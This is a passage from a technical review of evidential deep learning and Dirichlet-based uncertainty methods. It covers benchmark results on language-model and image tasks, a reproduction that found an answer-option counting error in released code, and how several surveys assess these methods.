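For the language experiments, Chun and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions and read its answer from the outputs for the letters A, B, C and D. The familiar questions came from OBQA, which covers elementary science, or RACE, which tests reading comprehension. The unfamiliar questions came from technical subjects in MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions.

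After this training, they adapted the model with each method on the much smaller validation set. One method, IB-EDL, comes from *Calibrating LLMs with Information-Theoretic Evidential Deep Learning* (Li, Rügamer and colleagues, 2025). It adds noise to the outputs that become evidence and discourages very large values, which Li and colleagues blame for overconfidence.

The table gives accuracy and AUPR in percent, with correct predictions or familiar questions as the positive class. All the AUPRs use top probability.

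| Method | OBQA accuracy | OBQA correct predictions | OBQA against MMLU | RACE accuracy | RACE correct predictions | RACE against MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 87.1 | 96.9 | 89.8 | 89.5 | 97.1 | 96.0 |
| Ensemble | 83.5 | 94.5 | 87.1 | 85.8 | 96.7 | 94.3 |
| Dropout | 86.4 | 97.2 | 89.0 | 89.7 | 96.9 | 96.6 |
| Evidential fine-tuning | 80.3 | 85.6 | 79.9 | 84.9 | 91.7 | 91.2 |
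| IB-EDL | 81.6 | 94.3 | 89.7 | 86.0 | 96.2 | 94.5 |
| ETN | 88.8 | 97.2 | 91.7 | 89.7 | 97.6 | 96.8 |

Evidential fine-tuning scored 10 points lower than cross-entropy at detecting MMLU questions after training on OBQA, and 5 points lower after training on RACE. Using mutual information lowered the OBQA result to 70.2. For identifying correct answers on OBQA, vacuity had an AUPR of 76.7, slightly worse than the AUPR of about 80 that random scores would get, which equals the model's accuracy.

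The small adaptation set was probably part of the problem. Evidential fine-tuning also lowered the model's accuracy by several points, which Chun and colleagues attribute to overfitting. They used a reverse-KL objective instead of Sensoy and colleagues' squared-error loss, so the result may not apply to every version of EDL.

ETN scored highest in both OOD tests, but dropout was within 0.2 points of it on RACE. The tables also omit an important baseline, the top probability of the original model before any adaptation. Chun and colleagues fine-tuned the model in the cross-entropy row a second time, which lowered its accuracy. ETN's advantage may therefore come partly from leaving the original model unchanged.

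### The same methods on images

Chun and colleagues trained a VGG16 network for the CIFAR-10 experiments on 95% of the training images and kept the other 5% for adaptation. The table gives AUPR in percent, with CIFAR-10 as the positive class. A random detector would score about 28 against SVHN and 50 against CIFAR-100.

| Method | SVHN, top probability | SVHN, mutual information | CIFAR-100, top probability | CIFAR-100, mutual information |
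|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 73.3 | – | 79.1 | – |
| Ensemble | 83.7 | 26.7 | 85.8 | 48.7 |
| Dropout | 68.4 | 72.4 | 74.1 | 78.1 |
| Evidential fine-tuning | 75.9 | 76.4 | 83.8 | 84.6 |
| IB-EDL | 62.4 | 61.7 | 79.0 | 78.9 |
| ETN | 85.2 | 85.2 | 86.7 | 86.5 |

Here evidential fine-tuning did better than cross-entropy, though its 2.6-point lead on SVHN is smaller than the uncertainty in the cross-entropy figure (±5.6 points). The ensemble beat evidential fine-tuning on both datasets when scored by top probability. ETN led the ensemble by only 1.5 points on SVHN and 0.9 on CIFAR-100.

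The ensemble's mutual information was no better than chance, which is unusual. According to the supplement to *Evidential Transformation Network* (2026), the ensemble had only three members, which differed in the order of their training data. They may have been too similar to disagree usefully.

The supplement also compares ETN with ODIN, a 2017 method by Liang, Li and Srikant that adjusts the top probability of an existing softmax network. ODIN's average AUPR over the two unfamiliar datasets was 86.4, and ETN's was 85.9. On the OBQA test, however, ODIN's AUROC was 0.50 and ETN's was 0.83.

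The ImageNet results are harder to interpret because adaptation greatly reduced accuracy for most models other than ETN. ETN kept the original accuracy of 79.6%, while accuracy fell to 46.0% with cross-entropy, 33.0% with evidential fine-tuning and 27.0% with the ensemble. The unfamiliar images were unusual photographs, sketches and artistic renditions of ImageNet classes, so this was a test of dataset shift more than of unfamiliar objects.

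Another baseline, the Laplace approximation, estimates uncertainty by fitting a Gaussian distribution around a trained network's weights. Its mutual information beat every ETN score on all three sets of shifted images. But its reported AUPR for identifying correct ImageNet predictions was 0.13 out of 100, which is impossible for a model with 69.8% accuracy, since ranking every wrong prediction above every correct one would still score about 48. This suggests an error in how Chun and colleagues ran or scored the baseline.

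### Four answer options scored as five

Li and colleagues had reported much stronger OOD detection for IB-EDL. They fine-tuned Llama3-8B on OBQA and tested it on other multiple-choice datasets, where AUROCs ranged from 0.855 to 0.948 for vacuity and from 0.881 to 0.892 for top probability. McNamara (2026), in *Rethinking Vacuity for OOD Detection in Evidential Deep Learning*, came close to these scores with Li and colleagues' released code, but not with an independent implementation.

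The released code set the number of answer options to four for OBQA and five for the OOD datasets in the main experiments. Of those OOD datasets, only CSQA has five. The other two, ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge, contain science exam questions, and 7,750 of their 7,787 questions have four options. McNamara traced the setting to the code for an earlier method, Laplace-LoRA, and also found it in the code for a later one, C-LoRA.

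The extra option matters because vacuity is K/S. If a question's Dirichlet parameters are 17, 1, 1 and 1, then S is 20 and the vacuity is 4/20 = 0.20. Changing K to 5 without changing S raises the vacuity to 0.25, a 25% increase, even though the model's answer is the same.

If the code does this only for the OOD questions, it can create a difference where none exists. For example, if three familiar questions have vacuities of 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12 and three unfamiliar ones have the same values, the AUROC is 0.5. Multiplying the unfamiliar values by 1.25 gives 0.125, 0.1375 and 0.15, all higher than the familiar values, so the AUROC becomes 1.

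McNamara's independent implementation changes only the numerator to isolate this effect. Standard EDL's AUROC on ARC-Easy was 0.840 with five options and 0.494 with four. Top probability, which does not use K in this implementation, stayed at 0.493.

The fifth option also changed S, because the released code added a parameter calculated from the model's output for the letter E. The increase in vacuity therefore varied from question to question. With no evidence for E, the new parameter in the example would be 1 and the vacuity would be 5/21 = 0.238, an increase of 19%. If the parameter were 5, the vacuity would stay at 0.20.

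The larger S also lowered the top probability, from 17/20 = 0.85 to 17/21 = 0.81 in the first case. This made the OOD questions look more uncertain by that measure too. With standard EDL on ARC-Easy, the AUROC for top probability was 0.871 with five options and 0.547 with four.

The next table gives McNamara's AUROCs for vacuity with the released code.

| OOD questions | EDL, five options | EDL, four options | IB-EDL, five options | IB-EDL, four options |
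|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 0.855 | 0.546 | 0.961 | 0.596 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.866 | 0.601 | 0.967 | 0.670 |
| CSQA | 0.873 | 0.650 | 0.941 | 0.597 |
| MMLU mathematics | 0.951 | 0.918 | 0.979 | 0.865 |

Once the counts matched, neither method detected ARC-Easy questions much better than chance. The change for CSQA is harder to interpret because McNamara had to remove the questions whose correct answer was E, which changed the test set. McNamara also showed that adding an option with no evidence to both the familiar and the unfamiliar questions leaves the AUROC unchanged, so the problem is the mismatch, not the number of options itself.

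### What remains after the correction

The mathematics questions were still easy to detect, with AUROCs of 0.918 for standard EDL and 0.865 for IB-EDL. Li and colleagues had used the correct number of options for this set, and McNamara gave the five-option figures only to show what the error would have done.

McNamara suggests that the ARC questions are near OOD for a model trained on OBQA and that mathematics is far OOD. A large language model has probably seen many science questions before fine-tuning, so low uncertainty on ARC is not necessarily a fault. When McNamara repeated the experiment with another model, Qwen3.5-9B, standard EDL's AUROC for ARC-Easy was 0.376 with four options, meaning the model was generally more certain about these questions than about the ones it had been fine-tuned to answer.

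On mathematics, the Dirichlet added little to the top probability, which had AUROCs of 0.912 for standard EDL and 0.914 for IB-EDL. Chun and colleagues found a similar pattern on OBQA, where IB-EDL's AUPR was 89.7 with top probability and 68.2 with mutual information. The counting error should not affect their experiments because they used the same four letters for familiar and unfamiliar questions.

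McNamara notes that the error does not necessarily overturn comparisons between methods that used the same code, since it applied to all of them. Correcting it can still change the size of a lead. On ARC-Easy, IB-EDL's advantage over standard EDL was 0.106 with five options and 0.050 with four. These results come from one training run per method, and IB-EDL's AUROC for mathematics was 0.142 lower in McNamara's own implementation than with the released code, so small differences between methods are not reliable.

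The reproduction broadly supported IB-EDL's calibration results on familiar questions, and McNamara does not dispute them. Li and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply.

The same error cannot occur in the usual image tests, because a CIFAR-10 classifier has ten outputs whatever image it receives. But it can affect other scores when the number of classes changes. McNamara's example is a 2025 language-model study by Nemani, Srijith and Kuśmierczyk, which used two-class product reviews as familiar data and ten-class questions as unfamiliar data. Its scores included predictive entropy, whose maximum is ln 2 = 0.69 for two classes and ln 10 = 2.30 for ten.

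## What the surveys concluded

Four surveys from 2021 to 2026 differ in their assessments of Dirichlet-based methods. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024) give the most favourable one in *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications*, where they describe evidential deep learning as giving reliable uncertainty estimates with little extra computation. Ulmer and colleagues are more cautious and call the approach a "viable option". Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, place these methods between the softmax baseline and deep ensembles at out-of-distribution detection. Gawlikowski and colleagues, in *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks*, question whether evidential networks can distinguish ignorance from ambiguity at all.

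The surveys mostly summarize experiments that the methods' developers had already published, and some of the surveyors are developers themselves.

| Survey | Date | Related methods by the same researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Ulmer and colleagues | 2021, published 2023 | None of those they list |
| *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* | 2021, published 2023 | A Prior Network for remote sensing |
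| Gao and colleagues | 2024 | R-EDL |
| Gillis and Trappenberg | 2026 | Ensemble methods |

### Prior networks and posterior networks

Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen cover classification and regression. For classification, they list ten "prior networks" and nine "posterior networks", using both names more broadly than the inventors did. A posterior network starts from a fixed prior, usually 1 for each class, and adds counts that it predicts for the input. A prior network outputs the Dirichlet parameters directly. EDL is a posterior network by this rule and in the survey's tables, although the survey calls it a prior network in a worked example. Gao and colleagues also regard EDL as a kind of posterior network.

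Ulmer and colleagues also sort the methods by the training data they need. Eleven train without out-of-distribution (OOD) examples, four use real ones, and four use artificial ones.

They explain what a single Dirichlet network gives up with this formula:

p(y | x, D) = ∬ P(y | π) · p(π | x, θ) · p(θ | D) dπ dθ

Here π is a set of class probabilities, θ the network's weights and D the training data. The last factor describes how plausible each set of weights is, given the data. An ensemble approximates it with several trained networks. Most Dirichlet-based methods replace it with one trained network, so the calculation leaves out uncertainty about the weights, and the spread of the Dirichlet alone has to represent the model's lack of knowledge. Ulmer and colleagues stress that nothing in ordinary training makes a network produce the right spread, which is why the field has so many losses.

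### What Ulmer and colleagues recommended

In one small demonstration in the survey, Ulmer and colleagues trained an evidential network, an ensemble of 50 networks and a dropout network on measurements of iris flowers from three species. They plotted the predictions for three test points. For a point far from all the training data, the evidential network gave an almost flat Dirichlet, as intended, while the ensemble and the dropout network favoured two of the species. The example shows the intended behaviour clearly, but the ensemble and the dropout network also became less certain at that point, and three points are too few to measure detection.

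They based their recommendations on published results and warned that the studies used such different datasets and metrics that fair comparison was hard. With that caveat, they judged PostNet and NatPN the best for image classification, in both accuracy and uncertainty estimation. Where training a normalizing flow would take too much computation, they suggested a simpler network with either Haußmann and colleagues' penalty or an entropy term that favours flat Dirichlets.

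The evidence supports the first recommendation better as a ranking within the Dirichlet family than as a claim about all methods. In the PostNet developers' own results, an ensemble beat PostNet on every image test with normal pixel values. Ulmer and colleagues themselves write that ensembles remain the state of the art on many uncertainty benchmarks and are often the most robust choice under dataset shift. The evidence for Haußmann and colleagues' penalty is weaker because their OOD experiment measured entropy only on unfamiliar images.

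### Their doubts about outliers, robustness and theory

Ulmer and colleagues object to training on out-of-distribution data because suitable examples are often unavailable, and because learning to reject one kind of unfamiliar input doesn't guarantee that a model will reject other kinds. They object to artificial outliers for the same reasons.

On robustness, they cite Kopetzki and colleagues' attacks as evidence that neither outliers nor density estimates make detection dependable. They speculate that networks may learn too few features to detect unfamiliar inputs, drawing on Dietterich and Guyer's (2022) hypothesis that networks respond to the absence of familiar features but not to the presence of new ones. For example, a picture of a frog with wings contains everything a CIFAR-10 network needs to recognize a frog. If the network's features don't capture the wings, PostNet's density estimate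 will stay high.

The theoretical doubts in the surveys come from Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), who proved that many of the losses do not make epistemic uncertainty vanish as training data accumulate. For example, Malinin and Gales's reverse objective sets a target Dirichlet strength of 101 + 9 = 110 for a ten-class image, whether the training set contains a thousand images or a million. A network that fits the target perfectly gives the same uncertainty in both cases. Khot and colleagues later found that EDL's uncertainty on two-class jets also did not fall as they added training examples.

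This flaw matters most to someone who wants to interpret the uncertainty as an amount of missing knowledge. A method with this flaw can still detect OOD inputs well, because detection depends only on how the scores rank the inputs.

### A survey by developers of R-EDL

Gao and colleagues focus on EDL and methods derived from it, and describe their uses in areas such as active learning, where a model selects which examples people should label next. Three of the four authors, Gao, Chen and Xu, also developed R-EDL.

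Their opening claim of reliable uncertainty fits poorly with a later passage about the original EDL, where they cite a 2020 finding by Sensoy's team that EDL becomes less confident near class boundaries but stays confident on OOD inputs. Their praise therefore applies better to modified versions than to the 2018 method.

Several of those versions train on outliers. Hu and colleagues (2021) used a second network to generate the outliers and trained the classifier with

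L = E_in[L_EDL] − β · E_out[K/S]

where E_in is the average over labelled images, E_out is the average over generated images, and β sets the weight of the second term. Subtracting the vacuity of the generated images means that raising it lowers the loss. Gao and colleagues present generated outliers as a remedy when real ones are unavailable. This solves the supply problem, but Ulmer and colleagues' other objection still applies. Corbière and colleagues' experiments support that objection, since detection depended heavily on which dataset supplied the outliers.

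Gao and colleagues largely repeat what developers reported about their individual methods. For example, they write that I-EDL outperformed EDL in experiments and that both of R-EDL's changes make its uncertainty estimates more precise. R-EDL is Gao and colleagues' own method, but the claim about it has some outside support. Tang and colleagues compared their own method with Re-EDL, a later version of R-EDL, and found that Re-EDL clearly beat EDL on both SVHN and CIFAR-100.

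### Disagreement over what EDL measures

Gao and colleagues report that most researchers interpret EDL's uncertainty as epistemic. But *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* states that evidential networks do not separate data uncertainty from model uncertainty and learn only whether they can predict with certainty.

The jet experiments favour the second view, because EDL gave high vacuity to many quark and gluon jets that were familiar but ambiguous.

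Gao and colleagues describe another score, dissonance, that should help to separate the two. It rises when an input has evidence for several classes at once:

Diss = Σ_i b_i · (Σ_{j≠i} b_j · Bal(j, i)) / (Σ_{j≠i} b_j)

Here b_i = e_i/S is the share of belief assigned to class i, and Bal(j, i) is 1 when the two classes have equal belief and 0 when one has none. The Dirichlets (20, 10, 10) and (38, 1, 1) both have a vacuity of 0.075, but the first has a dissonance of 0.65 and the second has 0. Dissonance can therefore identify the first prediction as riskier, while vacuity can't distinguish the two.

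But dissonance can never exceed 1 minus the vacuity, because it is calculated from the evidence. If training has pushed the evidence for an ambiguous jet close to zero, its vacuity is close to 1 and its dissonance close to 0, just as for an unfamiliar input, so adding dissonance as a second score can't separate the two cases.

### The 2026 rating

Gillis and Trappenberg rate methods as low, medium or high on OOD detection and calibration. For OOD detection, "medium" means clearly better than the softmax baseline but worse than deep ensembles, and "high" means comparable to ensembles. They rate evidential, prior and posterior networks together as medium to high on OOD detection and medium on calibration. They rate deep ensembles high on both. Methods that measure distance or density in a network's features without a Dirichlet are rated high on OOD detection and medium to high on calibration.

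The only evidence cited for the Dirichlet rating is the 2020 PostNet paper. The rating is reasonable for PostNet, which scored somewhat below the ensemble against SVHN in that paper. It is less informative about the family as a whole, because PostNet and the Prior Networks performed very differently in the same experiments. Gillis and Trappenberg describe their ratings as indicative and suggest checking those that rest on a method's original paper against standardized benchmarks.

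The surveys list three weaknesses of Dirichlet-based methods: sensitivity to the penalty in the loss, difficulty in setting the scale of the evidence, and overconfidence on far OOD inputs. Earlier results support all three. In the jet experiments, for example, EDL's OOD scores depended heavily on the strength of its penalty.

Gillis and Trappenberg's further claim that outlier training and density estimates remove the overconfidence on far OOD inputs is too strong. On Tang and colleagues' medical images, NatPN did much better than EDL, but it still gave many unfamiliar images higher familiarity scores than the blood cells.

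Ensembles have more evidence behind their rating, though not all of it is independent. Gillis and Trappenberg cite two benchmark studies, by Ovadia and colleagues (2019) and by Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2020). Lakshminarayanan, who co-wrote the first, helped invent deep ensembles, and Gillis and Trappenberg develop ensemble methods themselves. However, they recommend comparing methods using the same amount of computation, since much of an ensemble's advantage comes from training several networks. This would favour Dirichlet-based methods, most of which need only one network.

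### Where the surveys agree, and what they predate

The surveys agree more on mechanisms than on overall verdicts. Ulmer and colleagues, Gao and colleagues, and Gillis and Trappenberg all value how little computation a single pass takes. They also agree that a network with a Dirichlet output will not reliably recognize unfamiliar inputs unless something else in its design or training makes it do so. Ulmer and colleagues doubt that either training on outliers or estimating density is enough, while Gao and colleagues and Gillis and Trappenberg are more optimistic about these remedies.

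The two surveys from 2021 were finalized in 2023, so their conclusions predate DAEDL, F-EDL, GEDL and VI-EDL, as well as the tests on particle jets and language models. Ulmer and colleagues preferred PostNet and NatPN based on results with smaller images and tabular data.

Gao and colleagues posted their survey as a preprint in September 2024. *Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) cites the 2025 journal version, which can make the survey seem more recent than the research it assesses. Gillis and Trappenberg's verdict, from July 2026, is the newest of the four, but their bibliography omits two important critical studies, Bengs and colleagues' proof and Kopetzki and colleagues' attacks.

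### Why many favourable papers can be weak evidence

Most papers that introduce a Dirichlet-based method report that it beats earlier ones. Such results would be common even if the new methods were no better. Suppose twenty teams each invent a loss that performs the same as the old one on average, and each team tries five settings and reports the best. If each setting has an independent 50% chance of looking better than the old loss, a team has a 1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 97% chance of finding at least one that appears to be an improvement. About nineteen of the twenty teams would then have a favourable result to publish, and the other might not publish at all.

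Developers also choose which competing methods to test and how carefully to train them. For example, Charpentier and colleagues' version of the Prior Network seems to have detected SVHN images much less well than Malinin and Gales's did with the same outliers. Each team reported strong results for its own method, and counting both papers as successes would hide the conflict between them.

The papers are also not independent of one another, and repeating a faulty comparison adds to the number of favourable papers without adding evidence. The GEDL comparison appears to use results for weakly trained Prior Networks copied from the PostNet experiments. McNamara found that the code for three language-model methods contains the same error in the number of answer options.

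Developers' tests can still be informative, especially when the results count against their own method. Charpentier, who helped invent PostNet, also co-wrote the study in which small perturbations pushed its OOD detection below chance. Tests by people who did not invent the method are also useful. Khot and colleagues, for example, published both favourable and unfavourable results for EDL on particle jets.
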